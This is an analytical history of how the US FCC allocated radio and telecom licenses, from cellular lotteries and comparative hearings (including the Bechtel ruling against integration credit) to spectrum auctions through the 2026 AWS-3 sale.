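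The mills kept operating after the cellular drawings. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that regulators expected mills selling applications for wireless cable television to take at least $25 million from the public that year. The FCC had received nearly 36,000 applications for the remaining licenses, mostly in rural areas where it was doubtful that a station could make money. The entry calculation can underestimate the waste here, because people apply according to what they think a license is worth, and the mills had a strong incentive to exaggerate that value.

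In January 1996 the FTC brought six cases against application mills. It alleged that their telemarketers had misrepresented FCC licenses as passive investments and had failed to mention a rule against transferring a license obtained purely for speculation.

### Winners who sold

Fowler, who had favored lotteries, conceded in a May 1985 letter to a senator that many applicants had treated the lottery "as a sweepstakes." Gregson lists a plumber, an accountant, a real estate broker and a welder among the winners who had no intention of building a system. Companies that did want to build systems sent buyers to find these winners.

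A buyer named Ratliffe told RCR Wireless that he met a member of a winning group in the South who expected to get only $100,000 for the license. Ratliffe told him he was prepared to pay $700,000, which would have been several hundred times the average cost of an application. This is Ratliffe's own recollection, but the amount was modest for the time. Bazelon and colleagues write that some winners made tens of millions of dollars.

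Resale at least moved licenses to companies that could use them, and it doesn't seem to have raised telephone bills. Kwerel examined the thirty largest markets, where the original holders had also received their licenses free. On average, a carrier's price was 12 percent lower in the three years after the first sale of its license than in the three years before. In markets without a sale, prices fell 10 percent over comparable periods. When he compared only the year before a sale with the year after, prices fell 5 percent where a license had been sold and 8 percent where none had. Neither comparison suggests that buyers passed on what they had paid to their customers.

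His data also show that lottery winners were not the only ones who sold. By 1998, at least 38 of the 60 licenses in those markets had changed hands. But a lottery depended on resale from the start, since it did not try to find a capable operator as a hearing did. The winner was likely to need to sell to one, because a speculator would usually win if speculators filed most of the applications.

### Speed and favoritism

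Lotteries were faster on average than comparative hearings. RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report* gives the FCC's own figures for the average time from application to award, which were 720 days for hearings and 412 for lotteries. The saving of about ten months is substantial, but smaller than one might expect from replacing a trial with a random draw. The two averages may also cover different kinds of licenses.

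The steps before and after the drawing took most of the time. The FCC had to process thousands of applications, and losers could challenge the winner's qualifications. Quello had warned in 1984 that these challenges might cancel out the time lotteries saved. Blake reports that at one point disputes were holding up a third of the rural licenses.

The FCC's *Implementation of Competitive Bidding Rules To License Certain Rural Service Areas* (2002) describes four rural markets where the delay was exceptional. They still had no non-wireline license holder more than twelve years after people had applied. In one of them, Chambers, Texas, the FCC disqualified the first lottery winner, then drew a second and rejected that one for lack of character. Neighboring carriers could get permission to serve such areas in the meantime, so residents may not have had to wait for a second telephone company.

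The drawings did prevent the kind of favoritism that had discredited the television hearings. Thurman Whiteside could lobby Richard Mack because Mack had a vote, but commissioners had no vote in the lotteries, where balls drawn from a machine determined the winners. Applicants schemed to get more entries or to share the proceeds, but they did not need to win over an official to do so.

Officials still had discretion over who was qualified to keep a license. The FCC and its own judge disagreed about the applicants from The Cellular Corp., and in 2000 Congress ordered the agency to reinstate the original lottery winners in three rural markets. A lottery removes politics from the selection, but someone still has to decide who may enter and whether the winner is eligible.

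### Scattered licenses

A cellular company that owns licenses in neighboring markets can serve customers who travel and spread its billing and marketing costs over more customers. The lottery awarded each market separately and at random, so a company that wanted to cover a region had to buy the licenses one by one. Kwerel and Strack note that these negotiations can take years, because an owner whose license would complete the region can hold out for a higher price. A coalition with hundreds of minority owners would have been even harder to negotiate with.

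Elizabeth Maxfield, who helped build the industry's trade association, told Gregson that some carriers left the business because they could not plan around a lottery. Those that stayed had to pay the winners before they could buy equipment. She complained that the money was "going into the pockets of random Americans."

The lottery was only partly to blame for this. The FCC had divided the country into 734 markets, so hearings would have scattered the licenses too, though probably among fewer speculators. Some gaps in coverage also had causes other than a bad choice of winner. Lottery winners had five years to extend service across their territories, after which the FCC reclaimed the areas they had left out. It auctioned 14 of these areas in January 1997 for a total of only $1.8 million, which suggests that few companies wanted to serve most of them.

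The wireline licenses offer a rough comparison. Telephone companies seldom had to compete for them, so they could start building while non-wireline applicants were still waiting for a decision, and in most markets they opened first. They also had other advantages, including an existing telephone business and not having to buy their licenses from lottery winners.

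## 1990 to 1999: sham proposals, the Bechtel ruling and the end of broadcast hearings

The FCC never used lotteries for full-power radio and television stations, so in the 1980s an applicant for a new station still had to win a hearing if rivals applied. The best way to win was usually to promise that the station's owner would run it in person.

When the FCC published its criteria in 1965, two commissioners issued separate statements that Petro calls prophetic in *A New Trial for Solomon*, a 1996 law review comment. Rosel Hyde predicted the contests over "trivial differences" that Blake later recalled, and Robert E. Lee objected that a winner could sell the station to someone who would have lost the hearing.

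### How to earn 10,000 points

By the late 1980s the FCC was scoring integration with a formula, which Judge Williams (1993), in *Susan M. Bechtel, Petitioner, v. Federal Communications Commission*, later took apart. Each owner who planned to help manage the station earned

10,000 × (share of ownership) × (hours per week ÷ 40)²

and the applicant's score was the sum for all such owners.

| Proposal | Score |
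|---|---|
| Sole owner works 40 hours a week | 10,000 |
| Sole owner works 37 hours | 8,556 |
| Sole owner works 30 hours | 5,625 |
| Sole owner works less than 20 hours | 0 |
| One of two equal voting partners works 40 hours, the other none | 5,000 |
| General partner with 10 percent of the equity works 40 hours, and the other investors promise to stay out of the business | 10,000 |

The FCC called a lead of 1,250 points "clear", and a clear lead outweighed local residence, civic activity, broadcasting experience and minority ownership combined. A newcomer who promised 40 hours would therefore beat a veteran broadcaster and lifelong resident who promised 37. An applicant with a clear lead normally won the license if it was qualified and owned no other media.

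The last row of the table shows how investors could get full credit without working at the station. From 1981 the FCC ignored the shares of limited partners, who invest in a business but have no say in running it, if they were sufficiently cut off from the station's affairs. A group of investors could name one general partner who promised to work full time, and receive all 10,000 points. In a 1986 case, an applicant received full credit even though its general partner had paid $10 for a 10 percent stake.

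Petro notes that the rule let minority and female applicants raise money from outside investors without losing credit for managing the station themselves. But it also let investors put forward a nominal owner with little money and no experience, whose race or sex might earn the group extra credit.

Winners could also sell their stations sooner. From 1962 the FCC discouraged owners from selling within three years, but in 1982 it cut this to one year. It reasoned that a buyer willing to pay the market price might well serve the public better than an owner who wanted to leave. After a year, the investors no longer needed their nominal manager and could sell to an absentee owner for far more than they had spent.

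Applicants made some odd promises to qualify. Friends who owned a station together swore not to discuss it with each other. People who knew broadcasting promised not to help a relative who was about to manage a station for the first time. Justice Department lawyers described an applicant who pledged to leave her job at a Charlotte radio station, move to Lenoir, North Carolina, and run a new station there full time.

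Some of these applicants surely meant what they said, and nobody seems to have counted how many proposals were shams. The FCC usually believed applicants unless a rival produced evidence against them, so lawyers spent much of a hearing on whether their clients' rivals really intended to move house.

### The 1990 limit on settlements

Applicants for new stations, like renewal challengers, could be paid to withdraw, so a sham application could make money without winning. In 1990 the FCC limited these payments to the withdrawing applicant's legitimate and prudent expenses. It also tightened its check on integration promises by requiring winners to report after a year whether they had kept them.

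But limiting payments made real contests harder to settle. Suppose four evenly matched applicants want a license worth $2 million. Each has spent $100,000 and would need another $200,000 to finish the hearing. A one-in-four chance at $2 million is worth $500,000, or $300,000 after the remaining costs. Without the limit, one applicant could pay the others $400,000 each and keep $800,000 of the license's value, which would leave all four better off. With the limit, no one could offer a rival more than the $100,000 it had already spent, so the rival would do better to continue the hearing.

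Events in 1995 suggest that this happened. The FCC suspended the limit for 90 days in cases it had put on hold, and Petro reports that about 80 of them settled. But the applicants had another reason to settle, because they did not know when their hearings would resume.

### Selbyville, Delaware

The case that stopped the hearings concerned a low-power FM station for about 35,000 people in Selbyville and nearby Ocean City, Maryland. Nine companies and individuals applied, and four were left when an administrative law judge ruled in 1989. Silberman (1992) describes the three who reached the D.C. Circuit in *Bechtel v. F.C.C.*

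| | Anchor Broadcasting | Galaxy Communications | Susan Bechtel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed manager | Herman Stamps, a retired dentist | Alexander Soroka, a retired Westinghouse employee | An experienced manager she would hire |
| Connection to the area | None, but Stamps promised to move there | Soroka moved there around the time he applied | About 40 years of vacations, and a summer house |
| Integration credit | Full | Full | None |
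| People the signal would reach | 33,350 | 39,753 | 40,465 |

None of the three had broadcasting experience. Stamps had three partners, close friends for 25 years, who held equal shares and pledged to take no part in running the station. Stamps had three homes along the East Coast and a yacht, and had not worked since retiring.

The judge thought Stamps would keep his promise, so Anchor and Galaxy tied on integration. He chose Anchor largely because its owners were Black. He gave Bechtel only a "very slight" preference for reaching 21 percent more people than Anchor, since at least five stations already served the area.

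The FCC's review board read the same record and chose Galaxy. It noted that Stamps would not commit to selling any of his homes, none of which was in Selbyville. His partners had been active in an earlier application for another station, and one seemed unaware that their agreement barred them from discussing station business with him. In 1991 the commissioners, who considered the partnership genuine, reversed the board and gave the permit back to Anchor.

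Unlike the others, Bechtel argued that a station with a good hired manager would serve the public at least as well as one run by a novice owner, so the FCC should stop giving integration credit. The review board replied that it had no power to change the policy. The commissioners had that power, but said in a footnote that her argument belonged in a general rulemaking.

### The 1992 remand

On January 31, 1992, the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the FCC. Judge Silberman rejected Galaxy's challenge to Anchor's sincerity but held that the FCC had to respond to Bechtel's arguments.

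His reasoning depended on how the FCC had adopted its criteria. An agency making a binding rule normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them. The FCC had skipped these steps in 1965 by issuing a policy statement, which the law allows, but it therefore had to be ready to defend the policy afresh whenever someone challenged it in a case. The court added that an agency relying on predictions must check over time whether they come true.

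The FCC opened a rulemaking on all its criteria that year. But in Bechtel's case, it required her to prove that changes in its rules since 1965 had clearly removed the reason for integration credit, and found that she had not. Another panel of judges criticized this response later in 1992, in a case from Flagstaff, Arizona. The FCC then wrote a fuller defense, which the D.C. Circuit considered in December 1993.

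### The FCC's reasons and the court's answers

Federal courts must set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". To pass this test, the agency must give reasons that fit the facts and answer serious objections, though it doesn't have to show that it chose the best policy. Judges give it considerable leeway, especially when it predicts how people will behave, because it should know its field better than they do. But an agency can lose if its conduct contradicts its reasons, or if it relies for decades on a prediction it never tests.

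Williams, writing for a unanimous panel, found both faults. Any benefit from having an owner manage the station could last only as long as the arrangement did, and the FCC did almost nothing to preserve it. One year after starting test broadcasts, a winner had to report any departure from its plan, but it apparently faced no penalty unless it had lied in its application. It never had to report again. If it sold the station, the FCC did not ask whether the buyer would work there.

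Bechtel repeatedly challenged the FCC to name one applicant that had won on integration and then run its station as promised for an appreciable time. The FCC did not name any, though Williams assumed that there were some. Unlike a promise of integration, Bechtel's larger coverage area would have remained useful after a sale.

The FCC also had no evidence that stations with owner-managers performed better. After 28 years under the 1965 statement, it still asked the court to defer to its predictions. Williams found it telling that the FCC lacked even "a shred of supporting evidence". I think this was the strongest part of the ruling, since nobody was better placed than the FCC to compare the stations it had licensed.

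Williams also found the predictions implausible, because most large companies do not require their owners to be managers. The FCC cited McDonald's, which it said required franchise holders to help run their restaurants. Williams answered that only 12 percent of fast-food franchise contracts in a 1971 study required a full-time owner-manager, and that McDonald's itself owned more than 15 percent of its restaurants in 1991. This comparison is less persuasive than his point about the missing evidence. Companies choose a structure that makes money, which for a radio station may not be the one that serves its town best. Williams partly allowed for this by limiting his point to goals that businesses share with the FCC, such as responding to customers and obeying the law.

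He then went through the particular advantages that the FCC claimed for integration.

The FCC argued that people with their own money at risk would manage stations better. Yet its formula measured voting power, so a general partner who invested $10 could earn full credit. Directors of nonprofit groups counted as owners despite having no money invested. In the 1967 Farragut case, the FCC treated the officers of an insurance company's subsidiary as its owners, although the parent company belonged to 2.5 million policyholders.

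The FCC wanted the people legally responsible for a station to make its daily decisions. Williams replied that employees and absentee owners already had good reason to see that the station obeyed the rules. Employees could face fines or prison for breaking broadcasting law, and an absentee owner could lose the license just as an owner-manager could.

**Active interest.** The FCC expected owners who worked at a station to care more about it. Williams pointed out that an owner could spend every morning at the station and get no credit, because the minimum was 20 hours a week. He also asked why a small difference in interest should outweigh a large difference in experience. In a 1983 case, an applicant whose owner had 31 years in broadcasting lost to one whose owners had none.

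He added that the credit made promises less informative. Before the FCC rewarded owners for offering to manage their stations, perhaps only those who cared about broadcasting would have offered. Once the offer could win a valuable license while committing the applicant for a year at most, people with no interest in broadcasting had the same reason to make it.

The FCC said that an owner on the premises would learn what the community wanted by talking to visitors and reading the station's mail. It had no evidence that visitors told broadcasters much, and Williams could not see why reading the mail would take 20 hours a week. A longtime resident would probably know more about the town's needs, but the FCC treated local residence as a minor addition to integration credit.

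Finally, the FCC defended integration as more objective, because it was easier to apply consistently than other criteria. Williams called the criterion's precision a veneer. The FCC could not explain why it squared the hours instead of, say, cubing them. Two full-time managers who owned 75 and 88 percent of their companies would be a decisive 1,300 points apart, although both had control. The gap between managers who owned 55 and 45 percent would be only 1,000 points, although just one of them was sure of control.

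The scores also depended on what counted as management. In 1982 the review board accepted a community affairs director as a manager, but in 1988 it rejected a director of public and community affairs without mentioning the earlier case.

Williams had some sympathy for the FCC. He wrote that picking people who will succeed is a rare skill, and that any published list of the traits that lead to success would lose its value as applicants copied or faked them. He thought that letting commissioners rely on intuition instead would invite corruption. These remarks apply to almost any contest judged on merit, but the court struck down only integration credit and told the FCC to reconsider Bechtel's application without it, so comparative hearings remained lawful.

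### The freeze and the search for new criteria

The FCC stopped deciding contested broadcast cases on February 25, 1994. According to Petro, the freeze stalled at least 48 hearings and proceedings for at least 15 new FM stations. The D.C. Circuit sent at least 12 more cases back to the agency. In one contest that had lasted over ten years, thirteen of the sixteen original applicants had dropped out, one applicant had died and another had divorced.

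Losing the integration criterion halted the hearings because the FCC had tied other criteria to it. Local residence, civic activity and broadcasting experience could only add to integration credit, so an owner who did not plan to work at the station got nothing for them. The FCC now had to decide whether each should count on its own, and how much.

The FCC had begun reconsidering its main criteria in 1992, when it asked the public whether to keep, change or drop them. It also suggested replacing adjectives such as "slight" and "substantial" with fixed points and a tie-breaker. In 1993 it proposed extra credit for applicants who promised to keep their stations for three years. Williams noted that even this would fall well short of the permanent commitment the FCC had envisaged in 1965.

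The FCC took more comments in 1994, but the commenters disagreed widely and it never adopted a new system for commercial stations. It would have had to defend any replacement better than it had defended integration, and it had little evidence about which kinds of owner served the public well. It could have studied its past winners during the freeze, but that would have taken time, and Congress soon made the question irrelevant.

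### Auctions for old cases as well as new

The Balanced Budget Act of August 1997 required the FCC to auction new commercial broadcast licenses when applications were mutually exclusive. The act exempted noncommercial educational stations and some digital television licenses. For competing applications filed before July 1, 1997, Congress lifted the limit on settlement payments for 180 days. The FCC could auction the licenses that were still contested after that, but only the existing applicants could bid.

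About 150 contests with more than 600 applications survived the settlement period. The official report on the bill stated that the FCC had to auction the contested licenses, but the act gave the agency only "the authority" to do so. In *Implementation of Section 309(j) of the Communications Act* (1998), the FCC concluded that it had a choice and decided to auction them all. Two commissioners dissented in part.

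Their main reason was speed. An ordinary hearing took three to five years or more, and the FCC had well over 100 to hold. It would first have to develop new criteria and defend them in court, for a system it would use only for these cases and perhaps a few old renewal contests.

The applicants objected that they had prepared for a hearing and should get one. The FCC replied that most had applied after the 1993 ruling, when they knew the criteria would have to change. Earlier applicants, it said, could not have the contest they expected because the integration criterion was now unlawful. Without that criterion, nobody could predict who would win, so an applicant who was strong under the old criteria might do no better in a new hearing than in an auction. The FCC also relied on a D.C. Circuit decision that had allowed it to switch to lotteries for cellular applications already on file.

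Fewer than ten of the cases still unsettled had reached an initial decision before the 1993 ruling. These applicants had the best claim to a hearing, because they had already paid for most of one. The FCC auctioned the licenses anyway. It expected the applicants to demand a chance to present new evidence and arguments under any revised criteria, and thought a further hearing would cost the losers more without making them better off.

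The FCC refunded applicants' hearing fees, and the filing fees of those who stayed out of the auction, but refused to repay what applicants had spent on lawyers and engineers. It expected bidders to lower their bids to account for that spending, since they had all spent similar amounts. That argument is doubtful. If a license is worth $1 million to each of two bidders, both should be willing to pay nearly that much, whether they have spent $300,000 on lawyers or nothing. A winner who had spent the $300,000 would then lose about that much overall. Keeping newcomers out of the auction probably helped the applicants more, because fewer bidders usually means a lower price.

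Some commenters feared that auction winners would neglect small communities. The FCC answered that Congress had already chosen auctions for new licenses. It also said it was "far from clear" that hearing winners had a greater incentive to serve their towns, and the 1993 ruling would have made it hard to argue that they did.

Some applicants still preferred settling to bidding. The FCC had scheduled an auction of a channel in Middletown, Maryland, for September 1999, but withdrew the channel after the applicants filed a proposed settlement the day before the deadline. The Selbyville case was also still open that year, when the FCC issued *In re Applications of Anchor Broadcasting Limited Partnership*, twelve years after it had first sent the applications to a hearing.

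### Biltmore Forest, North Carolina

Zeb Lee had run WSKY, an AM station in Asheville, for many years when a new FM frequency opened in nearby Biltmore Forest in 1987. His small family company, Orion, was one of thirteen applicants. It offered its rivals as much as $2 million to withdraw, but they refused.

The commissioners chose Orion for its superior integration proposal, according to the FCC's *Liberty Productions, a Limited Partnership* (2007). They also disqualified another applicant, Liberty Productions, over its claim to have a transmitter site. Other applicants appealed, and the case was still in court when the D.C. Circuit struck down integration credit. In March 1994 the court returned the case to the FCC, where the freeze had already begun.

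The Lees went on the air that July with only temporary authority. They called the station WZLS, for "Zeb Lee's Station". In 1996 the FCC transferred that authority, in its *Biltmore Forest, NC* order, to a group of their rivals whose applications it had earlier rejected. WZLS had to shut down in June 1997. Before it did, WZLS and the rivals' station broadcast on the same frequency for most of a day and interfered with each other.

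Later that year the D.C. Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Ginsburg, held that the transfer itself was arbitrary and capricious. An order listed as the FCC's *Orion Communications, Ltd./Biltmore Forest Radio, Inc.* reinstated the Lees. WZLS returned to the air in January 1998 after losing staff and seven months of revenue, and Zeb Lee died that August.

In September 1999 the Lee family had to bid for the frequency on which they were already broadcasting. They came third, and the highest bidder was Liberty, which the FCC had disqualified from the hearing. The FCC reversed that disqualification in 2001 and gave Liberty the permit. In February 2002 the Lees got less than nine hours' notice to leave the air, this time for good.

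They had taken a risk by building a station before the case was resolved, and they had won the hearing on a criterion that proved indefensible. But they had competed under the FCC's rules, and had run the station for most of the years the agency took to decide what should replace those rules.

The litigation continued after the auction. In January 2004, Liberty applied to sell the station to Saga Communications, a larger broadcaster, and the FCC approved the sale the next year. Willsyr, another of the original thirteen applicants, kept filing objections until 2007. It withdrew them in return for $400,000 toward its legal expenses, and the FCC approved that settlement twenty years after the contest began.

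## 1993 to 2026: auctions and what they could not select for

The auction in which the Lee family lost its station applied an idea that was almost fifty years old. Leo Herzel, then a student at the University of Chicago, published it in *"Public Interest" and the Market in Color Television Regulation* (1951). The FCC was choosing between rival technical systems for color television, and Herzel thought it should instead lease channels to the highest bidders and let them choose the system. He took the idea from a debate about whether a socialist economy could use prices to allocate resources.

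Dallas Smythe, a former chief economist of the FCC, dismissed such proposals as "merely the fashion of economists to amuse themselves". Ronald Coase later recalled that he found this reply "incredibly feeble" and that it convinced him Herzel was right.

Coase (1959), in *The Federal Communications Commission*, generalized the argument. The same frequency could serve the police, a taxi company, an oil company searching for deposits or a film studio keeping in touch with its stars. He saw no reason for officials to choose among these users when the frequency could be allocated by price. An applicant in a hearing loses nothing by exaggerating the good it will do with a license, but a bidder who overstates what a license is worth has to pay for doing so.

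A government that sells a license can still attach conditions to it. Hazlett quotes the economist Jora Minasian, who suggested in 1975 that a broadcast right could specify how much time the owner must give to certain kinds of programs, just as a taxi license restricts what an owner may do with a car. Bidders would pay less for a license with expensive duties, so the public would in effect buy the required programs by accepting a lower price for the license.

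### Sixty-seven years of delay

The United States did not hold a license auction until 67 years after the Radio Act of 1927. Hazlett considers three explanations.

Coase's own explanation for the lack of auctions was that policymakers had made a mistake, because nobody had seriously considered using prices. Smythe's reply fits this explanation, but later events do not, because Congress kept rejecting proposals for auctions. Representative Henry Reuss introduced a bill to auction television licenses in 1958. The FCC began charging license fees in 1970, but the courts ruled that it lacked the authority and made it refund the money. President Carter called for auctions in 1979, and from 1981 the FCC and the White House budget office asked for them almost every year.

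Another explanation, public trusteeship, is that Congress had good reason not to sell licenses. The best argument for it is that the First Amendment prevented the government from writing the kind of program requirements Minasian had in mind, but the courts still let the FCC influence programs, partly because broadcasters had received a scarce privilege for free. In 1974, for instance, the D.C. Circuit considered the sale of a classical music station to a buyer who planned to play contemporary music. It held that preserving a viable format was generally in the public interest, noting in support that Congress had chosen to license stations "at no charge" instead of taking bids. If the government had sold the channels, it might have lost the legal basis for asking anything of broadcasters beyond technical competence.

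A free license could also encourage good conduct the way a lucrative franchise does, by giving its holder something valuable to lose. The brewer Coors could not watch how every wholesaler handled its beer, which spoiled easily, so it gave wholesalers profitable distributorships that it could terminate if it caught them being careless.

Unlike Coors, which knew what it wanted from a wholesaler, the FCC never managed to define what it wanted from a broadcaster. The results were also poor. Harvey Levin found that licensing policy seemed to increase the industry's profits without directing them into diverse or high-quality programs. Henry Geller, a former FCC general counsel who had once championed the system, concluded that it had long failed at renewal.

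Hazlett prefers a third explanation, which he calls franchise rents. He thinks politicians valued their influence over broadcasters whether or not the public benefited, and he sees this bargain behind the 1927 act. In the 1970s, FCC chairman Richard Wiley used meetings and telephone calls to press the television networks into restricting their evening programs. A trial court found that this violated the First Amendment, but an appeals court vacated the judgment because the FCC had taken no action definite enough to review. The fairness doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial issues in a balanced way. In 1987 John Dingell, who chaired the House committee overseeing the FCC and was defending the doctrine, remarked that if it were repealed he might propose making broadcasters pay for their spectrum.

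This theory also helps explain why Congress agreed to auctions when it did. In 1990 the Commerce Department valued all the country's broadcast licenses at about $11.5 billion and its metropolitan cellular licenses at about $80 billion. Telephone companies don't decide how to cover an election, so politicians gave up little influence by selling them licenses.

Hazlett infers motives from outcomes, and legislators who sincerely believed in public trusteeship would have cast many of the same votes. His theory explains why Congress left broadcasting out of the auctions at first, and why the House voted 408 to 16 in July 1996 against auctioning the new digital television licenses, which existing stations were due to receive free. It fits less well with the decision a year later to auction licenses for new commercial stations, although most of the valuable channels had owners by then.

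### The 1993 law and the simultaneous auction

Congress approved auctions in August 1993 as part of a budget act. Hazlett thinks the choice of bill mattered, because the budget committees wanted revenue while the committees that oversaw the FCC stood to lose influence. In 1991 Dingell had blamed an auction proposal on "unthinking dunderheads" in the White House budget office. He supported auctions in 1993, when a Democratic president was counting on them to raise $7.2 billion over five years.

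The 1993 act covered new licenses for services that charged subscribers, but not existing ones. Congress also told the FCC to make sure that small businesses, rural telephone companies and firms owned by women or minorities could win some licenses. So the agency still had to judge what kind of company an applicant was, but it could now act on that judgment by giving the applicant a discount on its bid.

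*Spectrum Auctions, Pricing and Network Expansion in Wireless Telecommunications* (Bauer) describes the simultaneous multiple-round auction, which the FCC designed with a group of academic economists. All the licenses for a service go on sale together. Each bidder first makes a deposit, which determines how many licenses it may bid on. After every round, the FCC publishes the new bids and sets a minimum for the next round. A bidder that stays inactive may bid on fewer licenses later, so companies cannot hide their interest until the end. Bidding stays open on every license until a round brings no new bids.

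The simultaneous auction was meant to avoid the scattered holdings that the cellular lotteries had produced. Suppose a company would pay $100 million for licenses in two neighboring cities but only $30 million for either one alone. Local rivals will pay up to $45 million for the first and $40 million for the second. In a simultaneous auction, the company can follow both prices and buy the pair for about $85 million. If the FCC sold the licenses one after the other, the company would have to pay about $45 million for the first, $15 million more than it was worth alone, before knowing the price of the second.

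Some risk remains even in a simultaneous auction. If the second rival is willing to pay $60 million, the company may pay $105 million for the pair. Once it has committed to buying the first license for $45 million, it would lose $15 million by stopping but only $5 million by continuing. The FCC has let bidders withdraw their bids in such cases, but they must make up the difference if the license later sells for less.

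Hazlett's figures for some of the early sales show how quickly the amounts grew.

| Licenses | Bidding | Number | Rounds | Net winning bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide narrowband | July 1994 | 10 | 47 | $617 million |
| Broadband, A and B blocks | December 1994–March 1995 | 99 | 112 | $7.02 billion |
| Broadband, C block | December 1995–May 1996 | 493 | 184 | $9.27 billion |
| C block licenses resold after defaults | July 1996 | 18 | 25 | $697 million |
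| Broadband, D, E and F blocks | August 1996–January 1997 | 1,479 | 276 | $2.52 billion |

The narrowband licenses were mainly for paging and messaging, and the broadband ones were for a new generation of mobile telephones. Together, the broadband A and B blocks had two licenses in each of 51 regions. The FCC awarded three of these licenses outside the auction as pioneer's preferences, which rewarded companies for developing new services.

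The first auction took five days, and the auction of the A and B blocks took a little over three months, while the FCC reported that hearings took an average of 720 days. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) uses a rule of thumb to estimate that auctions had spared the country about $17 billion in economic losses.

### The C block

The FCC reserved the C block for smaller companies and sold it largely on credit. Small businesses paid 10 percent of the price up front and could spread the rest over ten years, with only interest due for the first six. They also received a 25 percent discount on their winning bids, called a bidding credit. The FCC had originally limited this discount to small businesses owned by women or minorities, but extended it to all small businesses after the Supreme Court's *Adarand* decision in 1995.

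Bidders promised $9.27 billion for the C block, after discounts. The A and B blocks together had brought in less, although they contained twice as much spectrum. The D, E and F blocks together offered as much spectrum as the C block in the same 493 markets, but sold a few months later for about a quarter as much. Each of those blocks was smaller, and investors had become less enthusiastic about wireless companies, but the easy credit probably accounts for much of the difference.

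Suppose a license is equally likely to prove worth $200 million or $40 million. A bidder paying cash should offer no more than the average, $120 million. A bidder who pays 10 percent down and can walk away from the rest could offer about $182 million and still break even on average, because it would gain $18 million if the license proved worth $200 million and lose only its $18 million deposit otherwise. An auction on these terms therefore favors the company most willing to gamble with borrowed money, even if another company would make better use of the license.

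Some C block winners defaulted almost immediately, and the FCC resold 18 of their licenses that July. Others filed for bankruptcy, and in 1997 the FCC relaxed the payment schedule to prevent more defaults.

The largest winner, NextWave, had bid about $4.7 billion for 63 licenses, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC declared the licenses canceled for nonpayment and auctioned the spectrum again, receiving bids of about $16 billion in January 2001. But in *FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications* (2003), the Supreme Court ruled, eight to one, that bankruptcy law barred the agency from canceling a bankrupt company's license for nonpayment. The FCC had to release the winners of the second auction from their bids. NextWave later sold many of its licenses to Cingular and Verizon.

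The second round of bids suggests that NextWave's original offer was not absurd. The FCC erred by lending bidders the purchase price, which made it a creditor in bankruptcy court when it wanted its licenses back. The FCC then stopped offering installment plans but kept the discounts.

### Small businesses with $13 billion

In November 2014 the FCC began auctioning the AWS-3 mobile bands. Companies with average annual revenue of no more than $15 million could claim a 25 percent discount as "very small businesses". Two of them, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, bid $13.3 billion and won 702 of the 1,611 licenses sold.

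DISH, a large satellite television company, supplied about 98 percent of the amount the two companies bid and held 85 percent of the equity in each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum* (2025). It also had contracts to manage the construction and operation of their networks. Eight other parties objected after the companies filed the details of these agreements. In August 2015 the FCC ruled that DISH controlled the two companies and refused the discounts, worth $3.3 billion.

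Northstar and SNR then paid full price for about 500 licenses and defaulted on the other 197, including a New York license they had bid $1.3 billion for. They also went to court over the discounts and finally lost in 2023.

The arrangement resembled the partnerships that had won integration credit in the 1980s, in which a nominal owner met the criterion and outside investors supplied the money. This time the FCC was judging existing contracts, which is easier than judging whether an applicant will really move to another state. The FCC caught the problem before giving the discounts, but the spectrum still went unused for more than a decade.

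The FCC tightened its rules in 2015. It banned joint bidding arrangements, stopped the same people from controlling separate applicants, and required a cap on the total discount any small business could receive in an auction (FCC, *Enhancing National Security Through the Auction of AWS-3 Spectrum Licenses*, 2025).

### The order of checks in 2026

The defaulted licenses went back on sale in June 2026, in the first FCC auction in nearly four years. Congress had let the agency's general auction authority expire in March 2023. In December 2024 it authorized a sale of only the leftover AWS-3 licenses, mainly to repay up to $3.08 billion that it had let the FCC borrow to replace Chinese equipment in small carriers' networks. A tax law then restored the general authority and required the government to make 800 megahertz of spectrum available by 2034, according to Broadband Communities' *First FCC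 spectrum auction in 4 years yields $3.5 billion*.

The 2026 AWS-3 auction shows how the FCC now combines bidding with a check on qualifications. A company first makes a deposit and files a short application certifying basic facts about itself, which the FCC does not yet examine closely. Bidding lasted from June 2 to June 23 and took 72 rounds, according to Inside Towers' *AWS-3 Auction Concludes with All 200 Licenses Sold*.

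Under the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026), each winner must have 20 percent of its bid on deposit within ten business days of the agency's notice. It must also file a long application, including proof that it is entitled to any discount. It pays the rest of its bid two weeks later, and the FCC reviews the application only after that. A winner that defaults owes any shortfall when the license is sold again, plus 20 percent of its own bid or of the new winning bid, whichever is lower.

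On August 26, nine weeks after the bidding ended, the FCC issued 199 of the 200 licenses. *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau Grants Auction 113 Licenses* (2026) finds in one sentence that granting them served "the public interest, convenience, and necessity". The phrase comes from the 1927 act, but it is now a minimum standard that each winner has to meet on its own. The FCC saves time by fully examining only the winners, seven companies in this case. It doesn't consider whether a losing bidder would have been better, so a company that barely qualifies can beat an excellent one by bidding slightly more.

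Winning bids came to $3.57 billion. Verizon accounted for more than $3 billion of that, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction*. Discounts for small and rural companies totaled only about $540,000. The stricter rules may have kept out impostors, but the program did very little for the companies it was meant to help.

The FCC will start its next sale, of 160 megahertz in the upper C-band, on April 27, 2027 (Telecompaper, *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction*). The band's current users say moving them elsewhere will cost $4.33 billion (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule*).

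### What a bid leaves out

A bid measures what a license is worth to the bidder. For a mobile telephone network, the bid is a reasonable guide to the license's value to the public, because most of the people who benefit are paying customers. It is a worse guide when much of the benefit or harm falls on people outside the sale, as when a newspaper wants to buy the only television channel in its town.

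Suppose one company would earn $100 million from a license while doing $50 million of harm to others, and a second would earn $80 million while doing $10 million of harm. The first company wins the auction, although society would be $20 million better off if the second had won.

The standard reply is to put an obligation in the license. If every holder must keep harm below $10 million, and complying would cost the first company $30 million and the second nothing, the first can now bid only $70 million. The second company wins without the regulator having to compare the two. A well-chosen obligation therefore restrains the winner and also favors the companies that can meet it at the lowest cost.

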